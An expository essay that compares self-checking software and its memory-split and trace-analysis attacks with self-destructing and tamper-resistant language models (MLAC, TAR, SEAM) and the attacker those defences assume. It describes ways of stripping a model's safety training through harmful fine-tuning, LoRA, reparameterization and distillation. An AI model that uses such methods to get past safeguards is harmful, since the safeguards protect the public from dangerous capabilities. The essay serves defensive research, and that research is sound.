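# What self-checking code and self-destructing models assume about the attacker's environment

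## Programs and models designed to fail when altered

Software tamper resistance is the practice of building programs that fail when someone changes them. Software companies use it to protect licensing checks and copy protection on their customers' computers. Since 2022, AI researchers have similarly tried to train models that become useless, or at least no better than an untrained model, when someone retrains them for a harmful purpose. These are usually called self-destructing models.

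In both fields, a defender releases a program or a model's weights to the public. The defender then cannot control what people do with their copies or take them back, so any protection has to be built in before release.

### Programs on a machine the attacker owns

A program is a sequence of instructions, each stored as a few bytes in the computer's memory. The processor reads an instruction, carries it out (for example, by adding two numbers or jumping to another address if a value is zero) and moves on to the next. The numbers and text the program works on are also stored as bytes in the same memory, so a program can read its own instructions as if they were data, which makes self-checking possible.

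An example from *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (2001), by Chang and Atallah, shows why a developer would want a program to fail when altered. A program asks its user for a registration number and compares it with the correct one, perhaps through a long and well-hidden series of steps. But a single conditional jump then decides whether the user may continue, so an attacker who changes that one instruction defeats the entire scheme.

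A checksum is a number computed from a stretch of bytes, in the simplest case by adding them up. If the bytes are 12, 7 and 30, the sum is 49. If someone changes the 7 to a 9, the sum becomes 51, and a program that has 49 on record can detect the change. Two changes can cancel out in a plain sum, so stronger functions exist. Self-checking code computes checksums of its own instructions and malfunctions if they don't match the recorded values.

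A check can make an altered program misbehave without using a yes-or-no test that an attacker could flip. Chang and Atallah's sample check works on a register, a small store inside the processor, that holds the address the program needs to find its local variables. The check subtracts the expected total of the protected instructions from the register, then adds the actual instructions back in, four bytes at a time. This restores the original address unless the instructions have been altered, in which case the register holds a wrong address and the program soon malfunctions. Developers can also choose milder or slower responses, such as silently logging the change or crashing the program so much later that the attacker has trouble tracing the crash to the check.

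Protecting software from tampering is hard when the attacker fully controls the computer it runs on. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, by Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, calls this standard setting the hostile host. The attacker can change any code on the machine, including the operating system, and a determined one may tamper with the hardware too. The reverse problem, protecting a trusted machine from an untrusted program, seems easier, and engineers have many solutions to it, such as running the program in a closed-off sandbox. A hostile host has no component the developer can trust, but the developer can add special hardware or use a remote server that verifies the program. Self-checking code was attractive because it needed neither and ran on ordinary computers.

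Researchers in this field did not promise perfect protection. Chang and Atallah conceded that crackers with enough time could analyse a program and rewrite it from scratch. They aimed to "raise the bar", and for many companies, protection that lasted while a new release was selling well would be enough.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is released as a file of numbers called weights. A separate, fairly ordinary program reads the file and uses multiplication and addition to turn an input text into a probability for each possible next word. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and the largest current models have more than a trillion. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

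*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate the loss of control that comes with releasing a model's weights. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran only on servers under its control. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs do not help much either, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

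Training is the process that sets the weights. It needs a measure of error, the loss, which for a language model is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training then moves each weight a small way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

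The person training a model chooses its learning rate. If a model has a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², the best value of *w* is 3, and the gradient at *w* = 0 is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.6, and further steps bring it steadily closer to 3. With a learning rate of 1, it jumps to 6, which is just as far from 3, and the next step returns it to 0. Above 1, every step lands farther away than the last. If the loss were ten times as sharply curved, 10(*w* − 3)², the weight would already fail to converge at a learning rate of 0.1. Curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends around the current weights, therefore limits how large a training step can be.

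An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula above is the simplest one. Adam, a common choice for language models, uses running averages of past gradients to set a separate step size for each weight.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a finished model's weights and uses a much smaller set of examples. A hospital could use it to adapt a general model to its records, and someone could also use it to strip a model of its safety training. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, cite a case in which researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

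In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. This takes a lot of memory because the optimizer keeps extra numbers for each weight, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* to freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin, *A* is short and wide, and only *B* and *A* change during training. If *W* has 12,288 rows and as many columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. If *B* has two columns and *A* has two rows, together they hold 49,152. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

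On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one configuration, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA, with a few details set right, did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when there was more to learn than the added matrices could hold, when the matrices were added only to the attention layers (the parts of the model that relate words to one another), and in some runs with many examples per training step. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. An attacker therefore has at least two good ways to train the same harmful skill into the same released model, and they change different numbers by steps of different sizes.

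### Where the self-destructing model came from

The term "self-destructing model" comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (2023, first posted in 2022), by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues. They reviewed the existing ways to keep a model out of the wrong hands, such as export controls, licences and access on request, and found that most stop working once the weights are public. This can happen against the developer's wishes, as it did when Meta released its Llama model only to approved users and it leaked. Henderson and colleagues wanted a last layer of defence inside the weights themselves.

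A pretrained model saves an attacker data and computing time compared with starting from scratch. A self-destructing model is meant to remove that saving for a chosen harmful task while keeping it for other uses. In the test that measures the saving in data, an attacker fine-tunes the model on *n* examples of the harmful task, trying various settings and keeping the best result, and then does the same with a model whose weights are random. The difference between the two scores shows how much the pretrained model helps the attacker. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from scratch.

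Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain good at identifying a person's profession but become a poor starting point for identifying their gender. After 50 rounds of trying different settings, the simulated attacker did about as well on gender as when starting from random weights. Henderson and colleagues present this as a first step. It is evidence that such a model can exist, but on one narrow task and at a scale far below that of any model people worry about. The method also requires the defender to know the harmful task beforehand and to have data for it.

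That definition requires only that the model be a bad starting point for the attacker, not that it break. Later researchers took the name more literally. Wang and colleagues tried to build language models that lose their general abilities when someone fine-tunes them on harmful data, leaving the attacker with a model that can do very little. A resistance defence is training that makes harmful fine-tuning slow or ineffective without destroying the model, while a collapse defence is training that makes the model lose general ability if harmful fine-tuning goes ahead. Some authors use "model immunization" for work of this kind.

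Self-destructing models, like self-checking programs, are meant to make tampering harder. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical hope is to make this sufficiently onerous.

### What the safeguards take for granted

An environment assumption is something a safeguard takes for granted about the machine, tools or procedure the attacker will use. A burglar alarm with a sensor only on the front door, for example, assumes that the burglar will come in that way. An attacker who doesn't behave as assumed can defeat every safeguard that relies on the same assumption without learning how any of them works, just as a burglar who climbs in through a back window avoids every front-door sensor, however good.

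Self-checking code assumes that reading a memory address returns the same bytes that the processor executes from that address. Self-destructing models assume that the attacker will train the released weights in roughly the way the defender simulated.

To build a self-destructing model, a defender needs a simulated attacker, which consists of harmful data, starting weights, an update rule and a training objective. The defender shapes the model so that this attacker fails, and hopes that real attackers are similar enough. Designers know that the match will not be exact. Wang and colleagues, for example, allow for an attacker who picks the learning rate and the optimizer. But *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that after release the defender knows neither the attacker's data nor the training method, and that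 the attacker may also modify the weights before training begins. The paper asks whether immunization prevents harmful adaptation or only the procedure that the defender had in mind.

In 2005 Wurster and colleagues defeated self-checking code by making the memory that a program reads differ from the memory that the processor executes. The same attack code worked against any program that relied on checksums. Such a generic attack, which defeats every scheme of a class without the attacker having to study each one, is especially bad for defences that only add work for the attacker, because the attacker does that work once and can then go after every target. It is less clear whether self-destructing models have a similar weakness. The possible generic attacks on them are training with a different objective, changing the weights in a way that leaves the model's outputs the same (reparameterization),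 and distillation, in which the attacker trains a second model to reproduce the outputs of the first.

Whatever method a defender uses, a weight file does nothing until someone computes with it, whereas a running program can read memory, check the clock, examine the machine it is on and use the results to determine when to fail. In the common Safetensors format, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, a file consists of a simple header and raw numbers, with no executable content. Loading a file in the older pickle format can run arbitrary code, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page. A defender could in principle put a check there, but it would be ordinary code stored next to the weights, and an attacker could copy out the numbers without the check.

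A self-destructing model cannot detect tampering. The defender can only choose weights that make the attacker's own training steps do the damage, so the defense depends heavily on what those steps are. The attacker can also study this failure more easily than a program's. Chang and Atallah wanted crashes that came late and were hard to explain, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model can test it after any step and see when it starts to fail. The collapse ruins only one copy, so the attacker can start again from the original download with other settings. By Casper and colleagues' estimate, even an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

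## Self-checking code and the assumption that memory shows what runs

### Networks of guards

An attacker who finds a program's only checksum routine can remove it. The serious designs of the early 2000s therefore used many checks that covered each other as well as the rest of the program. Horne, Matheson and colleagues (2002) proposed one such network in *Dynamic Self-Checking Techniques for Improved Tamper Resistance*. Chang and Atallah proposed another and called its checks guards. A protected program could contain hundreds of guards scattered through its code.

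Suppose a program has a licence check and three guards. Guard A sums the bytes of the licence check and of guard B, guard B sums guard C, and guard C sums guard A. Altering the licence check sets off A, removing A sets off C, and removing C sets off B, so an attacker has to find all three guards and disable them together. Chang and Atallah extended this idea from rings to networks, where the attacker's work grows in proportion to the number of guards if a chain of guards leads from every guard to every other. Rings are awkward to build because writing the expected total into one guard changes the bytes that another has to sum, but Chang and Atallah reported that they had solved this problem.

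Chang and Atallah also used guards that repair code. Such a guard overwrites instructions with a clean copy shortly before the program reaches them, so the attacker's change never takes effect.

Even an attacker who has found a check may not be able to delete it. In the design by Horne and colleagues, later parts of the program can use a checksum in their own calculations. The attacker must then keep supplying the correct checksum, or find and adjust every place that uses it. Developers can also obfuscate the checks, rewriting them so that they do the same thing but are hard to follow.

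Developers could add guards with little effort. Chang and Atallah wrote a tool that automatically inserted them into finished Windows programs, and showed one program with 307 of them. They then timed a file compressor, a disassembler and a video converter with different numbers of guards in random places. When each guard ran only once, the programs took at most about 5% longer. When guards ran every time the program reached them, including inside loops, the programs took up to 32% longer, so developers had some reason to place them carefully.

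The tool could also arrange the guards differently in every copy of a program, so that a crack for one copy would not work on the next. Chang and Atallah wanted this to rule out "wholesale" attacks, and they described the balance between defender and attacker as "small effort to protect, large effort to attack". This seems right when the attacker hunts for guards one by one.

### What a checksum takes for granted

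To state exactly what self-checking code assumes, Wurster and colleagues wrote D(x) for the bytes that a program gets when it reads address *x* as data, and I(x) for the bytes that the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from *x*. Self-checking code needs

D(x) = I(x)

for every address that it protects. The guards verify D(x), but the user's computer runs I(x). If the two differ, the guards are verifying code that nobody executes. The designers had never stated this assumption, and on an ordinary machine it holds.

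Suppose a program's code is the four bytes 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a guard checks that they add up to 100. An attacker changes the third byte to 99. If the guard reads the bytes the processor executes, it gets 10 + 20 + 99 + 40 = 169 and detects the change. If its reads still return the original bytes, it gets 100 and the program keeps running, although the processor is executing 99.

This can happen because programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses in the memory chips using tables that the operating system maintains. The tables map memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. If pages were 1,000 bytes long, virtual address 5,020 would be byte 20 of page 5. If the tables mapped page 5 to physical block 83, the processor would go to physical address 83,020. The operating system can put any page in any free block, so several programs can share a computer's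 memory without coordinating their addresses.

Looking up a translation takes several memory accesses, which would be far too slow for every instruction, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small, fast store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Code and data tend to use the TLB differently. For example, a short loop may work through an enormous table of numbers, and the table's translations would keep pushing out the loop's translation. Most designers have solved this by building two TLBs, one for instruction fetches and one for data reads and writes.

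The two normally agree about where a page is, but the hardware does not enforce this. When the operating system changes an entry in its tables, the processor keeps using any old copy in a TLB until something removes it, and the operating system is responsible for clearing stale copies. In *TLB;DR*, Tatar, Trujillo and colleagues (2022) used this behaviour to study recent processors by deliberately letting the TLB and the tables disagree and watching which translation the processor used. Ertmer, Dumitru and Yarom later did much the same on five generations of Intel processors in *Reverse-Engineering the Address Translation Caches*.

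On a hostile host, the attacker controls the operating system and can make it read a page from one location and execute it from another. There is normally no reason for an operating system to do this. Wurster and colleagues kept two copies of a program's code in physical memory, the developer's original and an attacker's altered version. For the same virtual address x, their modified operating system returned the original code on a data read, D(x), and the altered code on an instruction fetch, I(x).

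Adding more guards doesn't stop this attack. All 307 guards in Chang and Atallah's example would read the original bytes and pass their checks, as would a guard checking another guard, so the attacker doesn't need to disable any of them. A better checksum function doesn't help either, because its input is still the original code. David Aucsmith's much more elaborate 1996 design, which uses encrypted code and digital signatures, fails for the same reason.

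Hiding the reads does not solve the problem either. Some researchers had suggested disguising the calculations that produce the addresses a guard reads from, which makes guards harder to find by inspecting the code. But the processor still has to distinguish reading data from fetching an instruction, however the program calculated the address. For the same reason, the attack still works when instructions and data are mixed in memory, a disguise Chang and Atallah had recommended. Van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster pointed out in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (2005) that a slightly modified attack could also record which instructions read the code, revealing where the guards were hidden.

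### The processors and the running cost

Wurster and colleagues built their first version on a Sun workstation with an UltraSparc processor, which lets the operating system fill the two TLBs separately. They tested it by changing what a program did while the program checksummed its own code, and the checksums did not detect the change. This version added six processor instructions, which ran only when the data TLB needed a new translation. The slowdown was less than 0.1%.

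For the x86 processors in most personal computers, they instead used segments, an older way of dividing memory that also treats code and data separately. They did not finish every component of this version, but they noted that PaX, an existing Linux security project, already used similar manipulations successfully for defense.

In the first paper they doubted that the attack was practical on PowerPC, AMD64 and ARM processors. The features they had looked at there would have let the operating system step in on instruction fetches but not on data reads. It would have had to intervene at every instruction, which is about as slow as simulating the whole processor. By the time the paper appeared they had found a more general method, which exploits the stale translations described above and needs only separate TLBs for code and data. The journal version extends the claim to nearly all the general-purpose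 processors of the day, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Processor | What lets reads and execution differ | Evidence in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraSparc | The operating system fills each TLB itself | Built and tested; slowdown under 0.1% |
| x86 | Separate segments for code and data | Partly built |
| x86, AMD64, PowerPC, ARM | Stale translations in separate TLBs | Designed in detail, not built |
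| Alpha | Replaceable low-level code that fills the TLBs | Expected to work, not built |
| MIPS | Nothing: the processor treats code and data reads alike | Attack fails |

The case for the untested processors rests on how they work. It is strong because the attack requires only a feature that designers had added for speed and were unlikely to remove. Van Oorschot and colleagues also described several independent ways to get the same effect, so a manufacturer who blocked one would leave others open.

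Processors have changed since then. Tatar and colleagues describe a typical modern processor as having two levels of TLB, the first still split between code and data and the second often shared. A shared level makes the two harder to keep apart, because a translation brought in by a data read can then serve an instruction fetch. According to the abstract of Jacob Torrey's talk *MoRE Shadow Walker*, on CISO Platform, changes to Intel's designs made the earlier splitting techniques obsolete, and Torrey then found a new one for the Core i-series and later processors. So a hardware change can stop one version of the attack from working, but the attack has remained possible through at least one such change.

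### Four marks of a generic attack

Emulators could already defeat self-checking code before 2005. An emulator imitates a processor in software and handles every read and instruction fetch itself, so it can easily return different results for the two. But emulators are much slower than real processors. Chang and Atallah's guards slowed programs so little that developers could use them where speed matters, and a cracked copy of such a program would have little appeal if it ran slowly. Wurster and colleagues used the processor's own hardware to separate reads from instruction fetches with almost no slowdown.

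Their paper stresses several features of the attack, and four of them together explain why it was so damaging to the whole approach.

1. It breaks an assumption that every scheme of the class needs. A checksum over code has to read the code, so no arrangement of guards can do without D(x) = I(x).
2. It requires no study of the individual target. The attacker can ignore the guards, and need not know how many there are or where.
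3. It leaves the attacker with a product of full value. The altered program does everything the original did, at practically the same speed.
4. It is cheap and automatic. Someone has to write the attack code once for each operating system, and it then works on every program that relies on checksums. Even the preparation of the original copy amounts to copying a file before changing it.

The attack removes the protection around an instruction without requiring the attacker to understand that protection, which is the hard part. The attacker still has to find the instruction to change, such as a licence check they want to bypass. Wurster and colleagues thought that trial and error would often be enough, since the attacker can now change the code freely and see what happens.

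Arranging the guards differently in every copy loses its value too, since the memory split works equally well on every arrangement.

Emulation met all these conditions except the third. Self-checking code had therefore always been open to a generic attack in programs where speed did not matter. For other programs, developers were relying on the slowdown from a known, working attack to deter attackers, and that slowdown later shrank. An attack on self-destructing models would have to meet all four conditions to do comparable damage to that field.

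A program also has little chance of noticing the attack. The operating system runs at a higher level of privilege, so a program cannot inspect the operating system's code or the tables that translate the program's addresses. A program may still detect a particular version of the attack from small changes in how the system behaves. But Wurster and colleagues expected the attacker to win a contest of detection and concealment, since an attacker can change a tool much faster than a company can update software it has already sold.

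### Checks that run the code

A defender can get around the memory split by checking code without reading it as data. Chen, Venkatesan and colleagues had proposed such a method, called oblivious hashing, in 2002. Dedić, Jakubowski and Venkatesan describe it in *A Graph Game Model for Software Tamper Protection*. The program runs a piece of its own code on chosen test inputs and computes a hash, a kind of checksum, of the values its variables take. Suppose the code doubles its input and adds 3. For the input 5, its variable takes the values 10 and 13. If an attacker changes the 3 to a 4, the values become 10 and 14 and the hash is wrong. The check depends on what the processor executed, so it doesn't matter what a data read would have returned.

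This requires storing the correct hashes somewhere in the program, where they may stand out to an attacker because they look random. Wurster and colleagues agreed that checks on intermediate results seemed immune to their attack, but said that such alternatives were usually hard to add to existing programs or slowed them down considerably. They knew of no replacement for checksums that was as easy to add, as fast and as independent of the type of computer. The other option was to rely on trusted hardware or a remote server, which self-checking code had been meant to avoid.

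Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger (2005), in *Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code*, kept the checksums and added a test for the split, in which the program changes its own instructions as it runs. Writes go through the data TLB, as reads do. On a split machine, the new instruction therefore lands in the original copy of the code, while the processor keeps executing the altered copy.

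A program can detect a split machine, where writes and instruction fetches go to different places, by modifying its own code. It overwrites an instruction that sets a variable to 0 with one that sets the variable to 1, then runs the instruction at that address. The variable would normally be 1, but on a split machine the processor fetches the old instruction and sets it to 0.

Giffin and colleagues tried their test on three processor families and found that it added less than a microsecond to each checksum. They judged that only slow, instruction-by-instruction emulation or special hardware could defeat it. If so, the repair takes away the attack's main advantage, although a program still cannot safely assume that D(x) = I(x). An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to go back to emulation, which slows the program down.

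The repair still leaves the program dependent on the machine. Operating systems normally let a program read and execute its code but not write to it, partly because attackers often break into a program by writing instructions into its memory and running them. A program that modifies itself needs an exception from this rule, so it gives up some protection against outsiders to protect itself against its owner. The operating system can also deny the exception, in which case the program cannot run the test and can at best treat the denial as a sign of tampering. In the hostile host setting, a determined attacker may also have changed the hardware, which no test of this kind can rule out.

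### Following information from the code to the response

Ten years later, Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, attacked self-checking code through a different weakness. A checksum is useless unless its result affects what the program does. The program may jump to different code if the checksum is wrong, use the checksum as a key to decrypt its next instructions, or mix it into a calculation so that a wrong checksum produces wrong output. In each case, information flows from the bytes of the code to the program's behaviour, and an attacker who can watch every step of execution can trace that flow.

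Qiu and colleagues recorded every instruction a program executed, and their tool went through the record twice. On the backward pass, it marked the memory locations that held executed code and any locations the program had used to produce that code, for example by decrypting it. On the forward pass, it followed every value the program had computed from the marked locations. If such a value influenced a jump, altered code that ran later or reached the program's output, the tool reported a check. In the four-byte example, the tool would mark the bytes 10, 20, 30 and 40, follow them into the sum of 100, and flag the instruction that acts on the sum.

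They found no third-party tools for the advanced schemes they wanted to test, so they built their own versions into a small program. The tool found every guard in programs with 1, 4, 10 and 50 guards. The analysis took 5 seconds for one guard and just under 4 minutes for 50. It also found all the checks in a program that unpacked itself in 100 layers with 50 checksums in between, and in programs that used the checksum as a decryption key or as part of a calculation. It raised no false alarms on seven ordinary open-source programs, including the media player VLC. The programs' source code confirmed that they did not check themselves.

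These are good results, but the test was rather favorable because the same people wrote the protected programs and the tool. They asked two companies that sell protection software for access to their products, and both declined, one because it feared bad publicity. The closest thing to a field test was running the tool on a widely used internet communication program. The tool found a checksum that the program used to calculate the address of its next step. A wrong checksum would have sent the program to the wrong address, and there was no comparison for an attacker to remove.

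The attack does not need D(x) and I(x) to differ, and the self-modifying code of Giffin and colleagues does not defend against it. The attack assumes that the program does all its checking itself, without a remote server, and that the attacker can observe everything the program does. A recording covers only the code that ran while it was made, so in some tests the tool found a guard but underestimated how much code the guard protected.

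By the four marks, this attack is weaker than the memory split. It exploits something every self-contained checksum has to do, and the search is automatic, but it produces only a list of the checks in one program. Qiu and colleagues said that the list does not directly provide a way to disable the checks, particularly where the program creates them at unpredictable places in memory. The attacker has to run a new analysis for each program and then disable the checks by hand. Still, the attack undermines the main strength of networks of guards, which was that the guards were hard to find.

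### A lower bound, and what the attacker may do in it

Most claims on both sides so far rest on judgement about how much trouble an attacker would have. Dedić and colleagues tried to replace that judgement with mathematical proof. It was already known that no method can protect every program against every efficient attacker, so they asked what could be proved about a more limited kind of attack.

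In this model, a program is a graph whose *n* nodes are pieces of code and whose edges show which piece can run after which. The developer hides *k* checks in the graph, each spread over *s* pieces of code. A check fails only if the attacker has tampered with all *s* of its pieces, and the program crashes only after a certain number of checks have failed. Both conditions delay the crash, to keep the attacker from learning much from any single one.

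The attack is then a game in which the program moves from node to node at random, and at each node the attacker can either tamper with the code or leave it alone. The attacker can also restart the program or guess a set of *s* pieces. A guess that exactly matches a check disables that check. To win, the attacker must keep the program running for a required number of steps without a crash while tampering with every licence check on the way.

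Dedić and colleagues worked out the attacker's effort for a case in which every piece of code contains a licence check, every act of tampering registers and half the checks must fail before the program crashes. In the first of two strategies they considered, the attacker crashes the program many times and, after each crash, gives one vote to every group of *s* pieces that had all been tampered with. Groups covered by real checks should collect more votes than others. But there are so many groups that even one round of counting takes work on the order of *n* to the power *s*. With 1,000 pieces of code, that is about a million if each check covers two pieces and about 10¹⁵ if each covers five.

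In the second strategy, the attacker hopes that some check failed in every one of *m* crashes, and searches only among the pieces that had been tampered with every time. Each further crash shrinks the search by a factor of about 7.4 at most. It also lowers the chance that a given check really did fail every time, by a factor of at least 1.6 or so. For a probability of success ε, the attacker has to search at least roughly

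*n*ˢ × ε⁴

groups. With 1,000 pieces of code, checks of five pieces and a 10% chance of success, this comes to 10¹⁵ × 0.0001, or 10¹¹. The attacker's work grows exponentially with the size of a check in both cases, while the developer's work grows much more slowly.

These bounds cover only two of the strategies that the game allows, and Dedić and colleagues call the model somewhat simplified and the estimate heuristic. The mathematics also makes five idealized assumptions about the protected program. The program moves through its code like a random walk. Small stretches of its code and variables look random to an observer. Tampering with part of the program makes the checks there fail, and enough failed checks crash the program. An attacker can stop a check only by identifying every location that it starts from.

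The game does not model an attacker who splits memory. If the checks are checksums over code, tampering no longer makes them fail, and the attacker can defeat all of them without identifying any. The exponent *s* then does not affect how hard the attack is. Dedić and colleagues were aware of this and suggested building the checks from oblivious hashing, which the memory split does not affect. The tool of Qiu and colleagues would presumably miss such checks too, because it looks for values that a program computes from the bytes of its code. But the model includes no move for recording a whole run and tracing information through it, so its bounds do not apply to an attacker who finds a way to do that for oblivious hashes.

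## How models are trained to collapse, and the attacker they are trained against

Self-checking code works only if D(x) equals I(x), but its designers never wrote this assumption down. The assumptions behind self-destructing models are easier to find because the defender has to put a stand-in for the attacker into the training objective. Depending on the method, this stand-in is a whole fine-tuning run, a single training step or only a gradient.

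### Rehearsing the attack during training

Henderson and colleagues called their method meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. The defender repeatedly plays the attacker while building the model. In each round, a simulated attacker puts a new output layer on the model and fine-tunes it on the harmful task for a small number of steps, *K*. The defender measures the harmful loss along the way and then adjusts the weights from which the attacker started, so that the same attack would have gone worse. The quantity to lower is

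loss on the permitted task − average harmful loss over the *K* steps

The first term keeps the model from forgetting everything. The defender also improves the simulated attacker each round by tuning the attacker's output layer and learning rate to make the attack succeed.

Raising the harmful loss can backfire when a task has only two answers. A model that is always wrong has a very high loss, but an attacker can turn it into a perfect classifier by swapping the two labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore gave their simulated attacker a final step that corrects swapped labels.

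"Self-Destructing Models" describes the real attacker as someone who picks the best training procedure from a large set, while the defender trains the model against a smaller stand-in set of procedures. In the paper's experiment with biographies, the stand-in set contained only ordinary fine-tuning with nearly optimal settings.

The defence depended heavily on the number of rehearsed steps, *K*. With *K* = 0, the defender removed information about the harmful task without simulating any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning then restored the ability as if there had been no defence. With *K* = 16, the attacker did about as well as it would have starting from random weights, even though it could train for up to 1,000 steps and vary the learning rate, the batch size and which layers to freeze. The simulated attacker could therefore be much weaker than the one in the test, at least on a tiny model, though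 both did ordinary fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues left attackers who add small new layers for later work. They also noted that an attacker could reset part of the network, but would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. Their method, TAR, is a resistance defence. It is meant to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject, or keep it refusing harmful requests, after someone has fine-tuned it. If θ stands for all the released weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the defender lowers

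λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is high if the safeguard has broken down after the attack, L_retain is high if the model has lost general ability, and the two λs set how much weight each loss gets.

For models of this size, working out exactly how each starting weight affects the result of a long attack would take far too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack's total change to the weights as a fixed shift, which lets them compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

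They also had to choose a training objective for the attacked model. When they trained it to raise the attacker's loss, as in MLAC, the loss rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps but stayed low in the later ones. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words after an attack. Eventually, this training kept the probabilities even throughout the simulated attack.

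For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attackers, each of whom changed all the weights over 64 steps with the AdamW optimizer. The attackers used two learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.00004, and three kinds of data. One kind was harmless text followed by harmful text, added because such an attack had broken an earlier version. When training left out this kind of data, two longer attacks that combined harmless and harmful text brought the model's score on biosecurity questions up to 58.7%. The same attacks reached only 29.7% when training included it, compared with 25% for guessing.

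In the full test, the defended model's biosecurity score averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks, which were 500 steps long by default. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and the best of four other defences ended at 61.3%. This large improvement again came from simulating attacks much shorter than those in the test. But the defence lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. The version meant to keep refusing did less well. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded, against 72.5% for the ordinary model.

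TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates that the defender had not simulated. Tamirisa and colleagues took this as a sign that the method is sensitive to which attackers the defender simulates. When they extended an attack to 1,000 steps, the result also began to depend on the order of the attacker's examples.

When the safeguard did hold, the attacked model usually had little general ability left. TAR therefore behaves more like a collapse defence than its aim suggests. A harmless user could ruin their own copy of the model by training it on data that happen to include some of the forbidden text.

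### SEAM and its three losses

Wang and colleagues designed their method, SEAM, to address a weakness they saw in earlier defences. Those defences slowed harmful fine-tuning, but the harmful gradient still led towards a lower loss, so an attacker who used a higher learning rate or more data would eventually succeed. SEAM is meant to arrange the weights so that following the harmful gradient also ruins the model's general ability.

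The defender needs three sets of examples. The first has 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, from a public collection called BeaverTails. The second pairs the same questions with refusals that GPT-4o wrote. The third has 4,000 ordinary instructions and answers from another collection, Alpaca. From these the defender computes three losses:

L_ul = −(loss on the harmful answers)

L_up = loss on the refusals

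L_sd = cosine of the angle between *g*ₐ and *g*_b

Here *g*ₐ is the gradient of the loss on the harmful answers, and *g*_b the gradient of the loss on the ordinary ones.

Lowering L_ul makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps to reach the goal, and each step can damage the model. L_ul could also spoil the model before release, so Wang and colleagues dampen it with a logarithm. L_up steers the model towards refusing.

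L_sd is the trap itself. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed, so lowering it turns them against each other. The full objective is

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

with α = 1 and β = 0.01 in most of the tests.

The trap represents the attacker as *g*ₐ. SEAM does not simulate a fine-tuning run, and its cosine term gives only the direction of an attacker's first step from the current weights.

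Suppose a model has two weights, a harmful gradient of (−1, 0.2) and a benign gradient of (0.9, 0.3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives −0.9 + 0.06 = −0.84. Dividing this by the product of the gradients' lengths, about 1.02 and 0.95, gives a cosine of about −0.87.

An attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 moves against the harmful gradient, which changes the weights by (0.1, −0.02). To a first approximation, each loss changes by its gradient times the change in the weights:

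harmful loss: −1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.02) = −0.104

benign loss: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.02) = +0.084

The attacker makes progress on the harmful task, but the model gets worse at everything else almost as fast. If the benign gradient had been (0.2, 1), at right angles to the harmful one, the same step would have left the benign loss unchanged.

These are plain gradient steps, but attackers usually use a different optimizer, such as Adam. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of its gradient's size. In the example, the weights would change by (0.1, −0.1), the harmful loss would fall by 0.12 and the benign loss would rise by only 0.06. The trap still works here, but the benign loss rises less for the same drop in harmful loss. The defender lowered a cosine that describes a slightly different step from the one the attacker takes.

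### Training the trap without the Hessian

To lower the cosine, the defender has to know how the angle between two gradients changes when the weights change. Calculating this exactly involves the Hessian, a table of curvatures that describes how a gradient changes with the weights. The table has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with seven billion weights needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which no computer can store.

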